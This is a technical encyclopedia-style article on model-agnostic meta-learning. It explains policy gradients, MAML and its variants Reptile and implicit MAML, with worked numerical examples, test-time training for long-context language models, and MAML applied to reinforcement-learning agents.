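# Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) and self-improving reinforcement-learning agents

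## Reinforcement learning, policy gradients and learning across tasks

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a machine-learning model so that it can learn a new task from very little data. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method for image recognition, curve fitting and reinforcement learning. MAML is a form of meta-learning, or "learning to learn", in which training shapes how a system learns as well as what it does. Meta-learning is appealing for reinforcement learning because agents learn from a reward signal by trial and error, which is slow. An agent that has learned how to learn is also a modest example of a system that contributes to its own improvement, which is why MAML comes up in discussions of self-improving AI.

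A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the usual notation bundles together as $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta)$ gives a single number for how badly the network does on some data. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the loss fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the other way and repeats:

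$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. The procedure usually starts from random numbers. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) point out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a good start can bring rapid progress, while a random one often means many more steps or a poor final result. In ordinary training, an engineer picks the starting scheme, the step size and the form of the update. Meta-learning uses a second round of training to set some of these.

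### Learning from reward

This section uses a test problem from the MAML paper as a running example. A two-dimensional "cheetah" robot in a physics simulator has to run at a target speed. At every time step the robot is in some state (roughly, the positions and velocities of its body parts), takes an action (forces at its joints), and receives a reward equal to minus the gap between its current speed and the target. The reward is 0 when the robot runs at exactly the target speed, and −1 when it runs at 0.5 and the target is 1.5. After 200 steps the episode ends and a new one begins.

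The formal version of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of moving from one state to the next under a given action, a distribution $P_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$ (the number of steps in an episode). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

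The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. For the cheetah it is a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Running the policy for an episode produces a trajectory $\tau$, the record of states, actions and rewards, and its probability is a product of terms from the policy and terms from the world:

$$p(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

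The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting therefore mildly favours reaching the reward sooner. When episodes have a fixed and known length, as the cheetah's do, one can set $\gamma = 1$. Reinforcement learning aims to find the parameters $\theta$ that maximise $J(\theta)$, the expected return over a whole episode.

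Gradient descent does not apply to this directly. The return depends on the physics of the world, which the agent does not know and cannot differentiate. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of algorithms, REINFORCE, that get round the difficulty. The trick is to work with the logarithm of the trajectory's probability. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, and in that sum only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the unknown physics drops out when one takes the gradient. With $\gamma = 1$ the result is

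$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sum_{t} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action the agent took more probable. The return $G_t$, computed from the rewards that followed the action, scales the step in that direction. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes, estimated in practice by running the policy repeatedly and averaging the results. The agent then moves its parameters a step up the estimated gradient, because the aim is to increase return. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this gradient as the foundation for almost all policy-optimisation algorithms in reinforcement learning.

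Williams works through the case of a single unit that outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With a suitable choice of step size, his rule becomes $\Delta p = \rho\, r\,(y - p)$, where $y$ is the output that occurred, $r$ the reward and $\rho$ a small constant. The update doesn't require any information about why the reward came. If $p = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the unit outputs 1, a reward of +1 raises $p$ to 0.37 and a reward of −1 lowers it to 0.23.

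The cheetah's rewards are never positive, so every return is zero or negative. Under the bare formula, a negative return lowers the probability of whatever action the agent took, so even good actions become less likely, though more slowly than bad ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, so that better-than-usual actions become more likely and worse-than-usual ones less likely. Williams allows any baseline that does not depend on the action, and Finn and colleagues fitted one separately for each task.

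He also proved that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that decreases expected reward. This guarantee doesn't extend to individual updates. A single episode credits every action with all the reward that followed, including reward the action did not affect, so the estimate becomes stable only over many episodes.

### The cost of starting afresh

This noise is one reason reinforcement learning needs so much experience. Another is that REINFORCE is on-policy, meaning that its formula holds only for episodes from the current policy. The agent therefore needs new episodes after each update. In the cheetah experiments, each gradient step used 20 episodes of 200 steps, or 4,000 interactions with the simulator, so a hundred gradient steps would require 400,000.

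If the target speed changes from 1.0 to 1.5, the reward function changes too, so the task is formally a different MDP, and the standard procedure is to restart training from new random parameters. This is wasteful, because most of what the robot had learned about moving its legs and staying upright still applies at 1.5. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing agent that often has to retrain from scratch when rain makes the track slippery, although nearly everything it knows about driving still holds. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough comparison for a toy problem in which an agent must find a goal somewhere on a circle around it. A standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn one such task, whereas an agent trained on many such tasks can adapt to a new one within a handful of episodes.

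### Two loops

Meta-learning treats whole tasks the way ordinary learning treats single examples. A task distribution is a collection of related tasks and the probability of encountering each. For the cheetah, the tasks are all the target speeds between 0 and 2, each equally likely. Tasks in a distribution usually share their states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or where an episode starts, and the cheetah's tasks differ only in rewards.

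Learning then happens at two speeds. The inner loop is the learning within one task: it takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ that the agent has gathered there and produces a policy suited to that task. The change in behaviour that results is adaptation. The outer loop runs across many tasks and slowly alters how the inner loop starts or proceeds. From here on, $\theta$ stands for whatever the outer loop controls, and $f_\theta$ for the inner loop as a function from data to policy. With $\tau_h$ for the $h$-th episode on a task and $G(\tau_h)$ for its return, the outer loop's objective, as Beck and colleagues define it, comes to

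$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau_{K+1}) + G(\tau_{K+2}) + \dots + G(\tau_H)\,\big]$$

The average is over tasks and over the episodes that the agent goes through on each task with the policies that $f_\theta$ produces. For each task drawn from the distribution, the inner loop learns for $H$ episodes, and the objective adds up the returns from all but the first $K$. Leaving out the first few episodes lets the agent try risky things in them, because failures there don't lower the objective, whereas with $K = 0$ failures count from the first step.

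During meta-training, the outer loop adjusts $\theta$. In one round for the cheetah, the algorithm might draw a few target speeds, say 0.4, 1.1 and 1.7. For each speed, it runs 20 episodes, which the inner loop uses to adapt the policy. It then runs fresh episodes with each adapted policy and uses their returns to adjust $\theta$. After many such rounds comes meta-testing, in which the inner loop adapts the policy to new tasks as before, but $\theta$ stays fixed.

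MAML tests each adapted policy on fresh episodes because an outer loop that reused the adaptation data could favour an inner loop that merely fits those data closely. Each task's data therefore come in two parts, one for adaptation and one for testing the result. Finn and colleagues describe the error on the second part as, in effect, the training error of the whole meta-learning process. For image tasks, the second part can be set aside in advance, but in reinforcement learning the adapted policy must collect it, because what an agent observes depends on how it behaves.

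The tasks are also split into one set for meta-training and another for meta-testing. A target speed of 1.37 will almost certainly be new to the cheetah robot, but it lies between speeds the robot has practised. A target of 3.0 lies outside the task distribution, so success at 1.37 is little evidence that the robot will succeed at 3.0.

Beck and colleagues name two drawbacks of meta-reinforcement learning: meta-training takes much more data than ordinary training on one task, and an inner loop fitted to one family of tasks may do worse on others. Meta-training makes sense when an agent has to adapt often, or when clumsy early learning would be dangerous. Their example is a cooking robot that practises in many simulated kitchens before it is sold, so that it can find its way around a customer's kitchen without breaking much. They describe this as an aspiration, and actual experiments have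 used simpler manipulation and locomotion tasks.

### Training on everything at once, and fine-tuning

Two more familiar methods also use many tasks, and it is easy to confuse them with meta-learning.

In multi-task training, one model learns a set of tasks together and receives a description of the current task as part of its input. The cheetah robot's policy, for example, receives the target speed, so it can perform well without adapting. Finn and colleagues trained such a policy as an upper bound and called it an oracle. A meta-trained agent isn't given the target speed and has to infer it from its rewards. Multi-task training is normally judged by performance on the tasks in the set, and meta-learning by how quickly the agent learns tasks outside it.

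Without the target speed, the multi-task policy has to compromise between tasks. If it also cannot observe its rewards, its best option for targets spread evenly from 0 to 2 is to run at 1.0, which loses an average of 0.5 reward per step.

The simplest version of the other method, pretraining followed by fine-tuning, produces such a compromise policy. It trains a single model on the available tasks, then continues ordinary training on the new one. The steps on the new task can be exactly those of a meta-learner's inner loop. However, pretraining optimizes parameters for performance before any adaptation, whereas meta-training optimizes parameters, or learning procedures, for performance after it. A policy that holds a steady middling speed, for example, may score respectably across the distribution but adapt slowly. In running experiments by Finn and colleagues, a pretrained baseline adapted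 considerably more slowly than MAML, and in some cases it was a worse starting point than random parameters.

Foundation models, which are very large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, do adapt well, so that result does not apply to all pretraining. Hoppmann and Scholz consider them an intermediate case because they adapt to new tasks as in meta-testing, but their training has no outer loop that scores performance after adaptation. A given large model may still have learned how to learn, and the label on its training procedure does not settle whether it has.

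### Early history

The idea is much older than deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis proposed using genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to evolve better methods of evolution, then to improve those methods in the same way, and so on recursively. Between 1990 and 1992, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and their colleagues tried to learn a "synaptic learning rule", the formula by which a network's connections change with experience. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell used gradient descent to train a recurrent network, which carries memory from one input to the next. The trained network could itself learn quadratic functions much faster than standard gradient training does. Interest revived with deep learning, as larger datasets and more computing power became available. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained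 a network to act as the optimiser of other networks, while two groups, one led by Yan Duan and the other by Jane Wang, trained recurrent reinforcement-learning agents whose memory served as the inner loop. In 2017, Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle presented an image-recognition system that learned both the starting weights and the optimiser. MAML, which appeared the same year, learns only the starting weights in its outer loop and uses plain gradient descent in its inner loop.

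## MAML: training a starting point for fast adaptation

Hoppmann and Scholz call MAML the first landmark algorithm among gradient-based meta-learners. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, which several later methods were designed largely to reduce.

### The algorithm

Finn and colleagues start from random parameters $\theta$ and repeat the following round many times:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
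2. For each task $i$, draw $K$ examples, compute the loss $L_i$ on them, and take a gradient step from $\theta$ to get adapted parameters $\theta'_i$.
3. Draw fresh examples from the same task and compute the loss $\tilde L_i$ of the adapted parameters on those.
4. Add up these second losses over the batch, and move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the sum.

Step 2 is the inner loop and step 4 is the outer loop:

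$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i \tilde L_i(\theta'_i)$$

The number $\beta$ is the outer loop's own step size. The algorithm discards the adapted parameters at the end of each round, so only $\theta$ carries over. Written out in full, the meta-objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \tilde L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

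The outer loop has to work out how a change in $\theta$, before adaptation, affects a loss that it measures after adaptation. By the chain rule, each task contributes

$$\nabla_\theta\, \tilde L_i(\theta'_i) = (I - \alpha H_i)\,\nabla \tilde L_i(\theta'_i)$$

to the meta-gradient. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_i$ at $\theta$, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. To see where the factor comes from, shift $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$. The adapted parameters shift by $\delta$ as well, but the gradient at the new starting point differs by $H_i\delta$, so the inner step differs by $\alpha H_i \delta$. The net shift is $\delta - \alpha H_i\delta$. If the loss curves so sharply that $\alpha H_i$ is close to $I$, the inner step wipes out most of the difference between one starting point and another.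 If the loss is nearly flat, the difference survives.

With several inner steps, there is one such factor per step, and the meta-gradient contains their product, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) write out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Software for automatic differentiation can multiply a Hessian by a vector without building the full matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. According to Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, one Hessian-vector product takes only a constant factor more computation than an ordinary gradient. Memory is the bigger problem. Differentiating through the inner loop requires storing the whole path that the parameters took, so memory use grows with every inner step.

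### What "model-agnostic" promises

Finn and colleagues assume only that a vector of parameters describes the model and that the loss is smooth enough in those parameters for gradient-based learning. Earlier meta-learning methods had further requirements, such as a second network to produce the updates, a recurrent learner or an architecture built for comparing pairs of images. MAML adds no parameters to the model, and the same procedure works for an image classifier, a curve-fitting network or a policy. The loss doesn't have to be differentiable if its gradient can be estimated, so the method also applies to reinforcement learning. In tests on simulated running robots, one to three gradient steps were enough for good performance.

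MAML is model-agnostic, but it still has other requirements. Someone has to supply a collection of related tasks. The tasks must share one set of parameters, so their inputs and outputs normally have the same format. A gradient computed from a few examples has to be informative. The outer loop also fits $\theta$ to an inner loop with a particular step size and number of steps.

MAML's inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, so it can keep running on a task that meta-training did not prepare it for. Nichol and colleagues consider this an advantage over recurrent meta-learners, whose learning procedure is stored entirely in their trained weights and may not work on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

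### Two tasks and one parameter

The effect of the factor $(I - \alpha H)$ is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter and two equally likely tasks:

$$L_A(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad L_B(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\,(\theta - 4)^2$$

Task A's loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and task B's is lowest at $\theta = 4$. The second derivative is 1 for task A's loss and 3 for task B's. There is no sampling noise, so each task uses the same loss for adaptation and testing. Let $\alpha = 0.25$.

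Joint training minimises the plain sum of the losses, so it settles at $\theta = 3$, where the gradients $\theta$ and $3(\theta-4)$ cancel. This is close to task B's optimum because, at the same distance from each task's optimum, B's loss is three times A's.

Now allow one step of adaptation. On task A the step multiplies the distance to the optimum by $1 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75$. On task B it multiplies the distance by $1 - 0.25\times 3 = 0.25$. So B corrects three quarters of its error in a single step and A corrects only a quarter. It makes sense to start nearer to the task that learns slowly and let the fast one catch up. The meta-gradient, summed over both tasks, is

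$$0.75 \times 0.75\,\theta + 0.25 \times 0.75\,(\theta - 4) = 0.75\,\theta - 0.75$$

which is zero at $\theta = 1$. From there, one step takes the parameter to 0.75 on task A and to 3.25 on task B. From joint training's 3, it takes the parameter to 2.25 and 3.75.

| Method | Settles at | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
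| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 14 | 1.125 |

MAML's starting point performs more than twice as badly as joint training's before adaptation, but more than twice as well after one adaptation step. Anyone who tested the two models without letting them adapt would therefore choose the wrong one for fast adaptation.

The best starting point also depends on the inner loop. With two steps instead of one, the model gets to within a sixteenth of its original distance from task B's optimum, and the best starting point moves to about 0.14, very close to task A's optimum. With no steps, the best starting point is 3 again.

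The middle row of the table is first-order MAML, a shortcut that Finn and colleagues tried in their original paper. It replaces the factor $(I - \alpha H)$ with $I$. It still takes the inner step and measures the gradient at the adapted parameters, but applies that gradient to $\theta$ as though the inner step had shifted $\theta$ by a fixed amount. At $\theta = 2$ the two post-step gradients are 1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel and $\theta$ stops changing. Full MAML weights them by 0.75 and 0.25, which leaves 0.75 and pushes $\theta$ further down. First-order MAML doesn't account for how little task B's loss after adaptation depends on the starting point. It still captures most of the benefit here, with a loss of 1.5, compared with 1.125 for full MAML and 2.625 for joint training.

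### The supervised experiments of 2017

Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves. Each task was a sine curve with its own amplitude and phase, which a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units had to predict from a few points. They meta-trained the network with 10 points and one gradient step. At test time it got as few as 5 points from a new curve. Its mean squared error after one step was 0.67, against 2.41 for a network that had pretrained on all the curves together and then taken one fine-tuning step. After ten steps the errors were 0.35 and 2.19. The MAML network kept improving well beyond the first step, although the outer loop had optimised for only one. It could also predict the curve across the whole input range when all the points lay in one half, so it had learned something about the general shape of sine waves.

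Pretraining does badly here because a single network has to compromise between the different curves, as it does between the cheetah's target speeds. Nichol and colleagues used a version in which the phase ranges over a full circle, so the curves average to exactly zero everywhere. A network that always outputs zero then minimises the expected loss, so joint training learns nothing useful. A meta-trained network also outputs roughly zero before it adapts, but it responds differently to a gradient step.

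Averaging parameters doesn't work either. Finn and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 500 curves, all to an error below 0.02, and used the average of their parameters as a starting point. The error after one step from there was 4.19. The best of their regularised variants reached 2.91, which was still worse than pretraining.

The better-known result is on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs with 64 classes for training, 12 for validation and 24 for testing. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, the model gets one labelled image from each of five new classes and has to sort further images into those classes, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. MAML reached 48.70%, first-order MAML 48.07%, and the strongest earlier meta-learner in the comparison 43.56%. Fine-tuning a conventionally trained network reached 28.86%, but this was a weak baseline, since a nearest-neighbour method reached 41.08%.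 With five images per class, first-order MAML scored 63.15% and full MAML 63.11%.

So the second derivatives, which make MAML computationally demanding, made almost no measurable difference on this test. In the one-image case, the 95% confidence intervals were nearly two percentage points either way. Finn and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation that networks with the common ReLU activation are locally almost linear, so most second derivatives may be close to zero. Dropping the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster. These scores don't show how far the network learns anything new in a few such steps and how far it reuses features it already had.

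The way Finn and colleagues used batch normalisation complicates comparisons. This type of layer rescales signals by averages taken over a batch of images, and they let the model classify a task's test images as one batch, so information could pass between test images. Nichol and colleagues tested their own method both ways on the same benchmark, and its accuracy was 49.97% with this sharing and 47.07% without it. That difference is larger than any between the versions of MAML.

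### Reptile

Nichol and colleagues took the hint that second derivatives matter little and went further. Their algorithm, Reptile, draws a task, trains on it for $k$ ordinary gradient steps to reach parameters $\theta'$, and then moves the starting point part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

Reptile doesn't differentiate through the inner loop or require holding back part of each task's data for testing. With $k = 1$ it is exactly joint training, because the move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is a single gradient descent step on the task's loss. The two algorithms differ only when $k$ is 2 or more. In the two-task example, Reptile settles at 3 with one inner step, at 2.73 with two, and at 2, midway between the two optima, with very many. This fits one of Nichol and colleagues' explanations, that Reptile converges toward a point close to the solutions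 of every task, though they warn that the argument is informal.

Their more careful argument expands the updates for small step sizes. Suppose that the inner loop sees two batches of data from the same task. Write $g$ for the gradient that joint training would follow and $c$ for a term that measures how the agreement between the two batches' gradients (their dot product) changes with $\theta$. On average, and ignoring smaller terms, the three outer gradients are

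$$\text{MAML: } g - 2\alpha c, \qquad \text{first-order MAML: } g - \alpha c, \qquad \text{Reptile: } 2g - \alpha c$$

The outer loop steps against these gradients. The $g$ part moves the parameters towards the joint-training solution. The $c$ part moves them towards where the two batches' gradients point in similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps on the other, which is what learning quickly from a few examples requires. All three methods' gradients contain both parts, and MAML's has the most $c$ relative to $g$. First-order MAML discards the second-derivative factor but keeps some of the $c$ part, because it evaluates its gradient at the parameters after the inner step. The relative weight of $c$ grows with the step size and the number of inner steps, although the approximation holds only while both are small.

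The same algebra applies to any stochastic gradient descent that takes several steps on related data. Nichol and colleagues infer that ordinary training already performs a weak MAML-like update, which may partly explain why pretraining followed by fine-tuning works so well. They expected that combination to remain a strong baseline. In reinforcement learning, they reported only negative results for Reptile because joint training was hard to improve on.

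*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) says that Reptile needs less time and memory than MAML but has a weaker theoretical basis, since it does not directly optimise for fast learning. For many people, the saving is reason enough to choose Reptile. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), which applies few-shot learning to detecting users with multiple accounts, uses Reptile because it performs about as well as MAML and needs less computation.

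### Implicit MAML

Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the exact meta-gradient and got rid of the stored path. They first change the inner loop. Instead of stopping after a few steps, the model trains on the task to convergence, with a penalty for straying from the start:

$$\theta'_i = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L_i(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \phi - \theta\rVert^2$$

The penalty stops the model from overfitting a few examples, as early stopping does in MAML. It also keeps the result dependent on $\theta$. Without it, a long inner loop would tend to erase the influence of the starting point. In the two-task example, ten steps leave about 6% of an initial difference on task A and about a millionth on task B, so the outer loop would have almost no signal for improving $\theta$.

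At the solution the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so $\nabla L_i(\theta'_i) + \lambda(\theta'_i - \theta) = 0$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\theta$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d\theta'_i}{d\theta} = \Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}H_i\Big)^{-1}$$

with $H_i$ now taken at $\theta'_i$. This matrix plays the part that $(I - \alpha H_i)$ plays in MAML. With $\lambda = 1$ it comes to ½ for task A and ¼ for task B, so again the steeper task depends less on the start. The formula involves only the end point of the inner loop, so the path does not matter, and any optimiser will do, including ones that nobody could differentiate through. The algorithm avoids inverting the matrix by using conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products; five iterations were enough in the experiments.

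The memory saving is large. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, MAML filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 inner steps, while implicit MAML's use stayed constant however many steps it took. Its computing cost was close to that of first-order MAML plus a fixed overhead. Rajeswaran and colleagues put the accuracies side by side:

| Method | Memory as inner steps increase | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot |
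|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | grows with each step | 95.8% | 48.70% |
| First-order MAML | constant | 89.4% | 48.07% |
| Reptile | constant | 89.4% | 49.97% |
| Implicit MAML, gradient descent | constant | 94.5% | 48.96% |
| Implicit MAML, second-order optimiser | constant | 96.2% | 49.30% |

The methods score about the same on MiniImagenet. In the Omniglot column, the first-order shortcuts score about six percentage points lower than full MAML, so the finding that second derivatives are unnecessary depends on the test. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that none of these methods was state of the art on the benchmark by 2019.

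The theory behind implicit MAML requires more assumptions than MAML does. The penalised inner problem must have a single well-behaved minimum, which a large enough $\lambda$ can ensure, but a larger $\lambda$ also allows less adaptation. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) objected that the proof relies on strong continuity assumptions that may fail on complicated problems, and asked how often they fail in practice.

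### Language models that learn while they read

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that process long text. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has attention layers, which use information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), and MLP layers, which process each token separately. With full attention, the model processes each new token using all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. A sliding window limits attention to the most recent tokens, which keeps the computation per token constant but loses the information in tokens outside the window.

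Tandon and colleagues use a sliding window and let the model learn from the text as it reads. The model predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and periodically takes a gradient step on the errors. What it has read thus leaves a trace in its weights. This is an inner loop, and each text is a task. The outer loop trains the initial weights $W_0$ through gradients of gradients, as in MAML, on the average loss over the whole text:

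$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the error on token $t$, and $W_{t-1}$ are the weights after learning from the tokens before it. This is the simplest case, with one gradient step per token. An older technique, dynamic evaluation, also trains on the text being processed, but it starts from weights that ordinary training optimised for use without further steps. Comparing the two isolates the effect of meta-training. In a small model with no attention, on texts of 128 tokens, gradient steps from ordinarily trained weights improved performance only slightly, while the same steps from meta-trained weights made the model perform almost as well as one with full attention.

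The full-size design uses a window of about 8,000 tokens and takes one gradient step for every 1,000. Larger batches gave clearly worse predictions, while smaller ones made training unstable and used the hardware inefficiently. Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network change during reading, because updating the attention layers in the inner loop destabilised the outer loop. Each block in that quarter also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve brought little more improvement.

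The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. From 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of context, it kept a small, steady advantage in prediction over a transformer with full attention, while other designs with constant compute per token fell behind as the text grew. At 128,000 tokens, it processed text 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention transformer. The advantage in prediction was also small in a 760-million-parameter version, which had a loss of 2.825 without the gradient steps and 2.805 with them, compared with 2.827 for the ordinary transformer.

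Most of the advantage over full attention comes from the early part of a text, and some of it appears before the model has taken its first gradient step. In the two-task example, by contrast, the meta-trained start was worse until it adapted. The results differ because MAML's outer loop scores only the adapted parameters, whereas this one scores every token, including those the model reads with its initial weights. (If the two-task objective counted the losses both before and after the step, the best start would be about 2.68, close to joint training's 3.) Tandon and colleagues suggest that their initial weights can even beat a conventional model's because they need to be good only for the text immediately ahead, and later steps will produce weights for the rest. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it separately.

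Learning from a text in this way compresses it, which loses detail. One test involved retrieving a pass key buried in irrelevant text. With 128,000 tokens of context, the model with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and the meta-trained model 6%, about the same as a model with a plain sliding window. The method is therefore poorly suited to exact recall from long documents. The evaluation also doesn't reflect how people use language models, since none of these models had instruction training or reinforcement learning.

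This set-up can use any long enough text as a task, whereas MAML's inner loop learns from a whole dataset at a time, so a large collection of datasets has to be assembled for its outer loop. Like MAML, it needs gradients of gradients, which the fast attention software used to train other transformers doesn't support. Partly for that reason, training was 3.4 times slower than for a full-attention transformer at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining takes place. At 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times faster. Tandon and colleagues propose pretraining an ordinary transformer first and meta-training only from there, which would confine the slow procedure to a small share of the total training, but they leave that to future work.

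## Applying MAML to reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent has to gather its own data for adaptation, whereas an image classifier gets the same labelled pictures whatever its starting parameters are. The agent's first policy is the meta-initialisation, so the starting parameters determine both where adaptation begins and what data it uses. An agent can start from parameters that are well suited to gradient steps and still fail because it never does anything that would reveal which task it faces.

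### The algorithm with sampled episodes

Finn and colleagues keep the structure of supervised MAML but replace the examples with episodes. On each task, the agent runs $K$ episodes with the starting policy $\pi_\theta$, estimates the policy gradient $\hat g$ from them with REINFORCE, and updates its parameters to $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \hat g$. The outer update uses returns from new episodes run with the adapted policy $\pi_{\theta'}$. Because REINFORCE is on-policy, each further inner step also needs new episodes, so three adaptation steps on the cheetah task require 60 episodes.

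For the outer update, Finn and colleagues used trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much a policy can change in one update. TRPO already needs second derivatives, so combining it with MAML would require third derivatives, which they avoided by using a numerical approximation.

Meta-training requires far more simulation than adapting to a new task. With 40 tasks per round and up to 500 rounds, the cheetah's episodes before adaptation alone can total 80 million simulator steps, compared with 4,000 for one gradient step on a new task.

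### A two-armed bandit

In the smallest useful example, an agent makes a single choice between arms A and B. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Two tasks are equally likely. In task A, arm A gives the reward of 1, and in task B, arm B does. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and the agent pulls arm A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The inner step size is $\alpha = 8$.

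| Start | Chance of pulling A | Average reward before adaptation | After one exact gradient step | Chance that ten pulls never include B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.1% |
| $\theta = 3$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 62% |

Before adaptation, the two starts are equally good on average, because the start at $\theta = 3$ gains as much on task A as it loses on task B. The size of the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $\theta = 0$. One step from there moves the parameter by 2 toward the paying arm, which the agent then pulls 88% of the time. At $\theta = 3$ the gradient is only 0.045, so one step on task B moves the parameter to 2.64, and the agent still pulls arm A 93% of the time.

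That calculation uses the exact gradient, but a real agent has to estimate the gradient from its pulls. Starting from $\theta = 3$ with ten pulls, it has a 62% chance of never trying arm B. If arm B is the rewarded arm and the agent never tries it, all ten rewards are zero. The estimated gradient is then also zero, so adaptation changes nothing, no matter how many gradient steps the agent takes on those ten pulls.

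### Two terms in the meta-gradient

The outer loop needs the gradient of the return after adaptation. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the episodes before adaptation and $\tau'$ for an episode after it. For one task, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \sim \pi_\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_{\theta'}}\big[G(\tau')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \hat g(\theta, \mathcal{D})$$

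The parameters $\theta$ enter twice. They affect $\theta'$, and so the adapted policy's behaviour, and they also affect which data $\mathcal{D}$ the agent is likely to collect. The product rule gives one term for each, and the logarithm trick behind REINFORCE turns both into averages that the agent can estimate from episodes:

$$\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau')\big]}_{\text{behaviour term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{data term}}$$

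Here $\log \pi_\theta(\mathcal{D})$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of every action in the adaptation data, and $\log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau')$ is the same sum for the later episode. The behaviour term shifts $\theta$ so that the adapted policy does better given the data the agent collected. It contains the same kind of second derivatives as supervised MAML. The data term raises the probability of early actions that preceded high returns, regardless of the rewards those actions earned themselves. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) and *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) both derive this two-term form.

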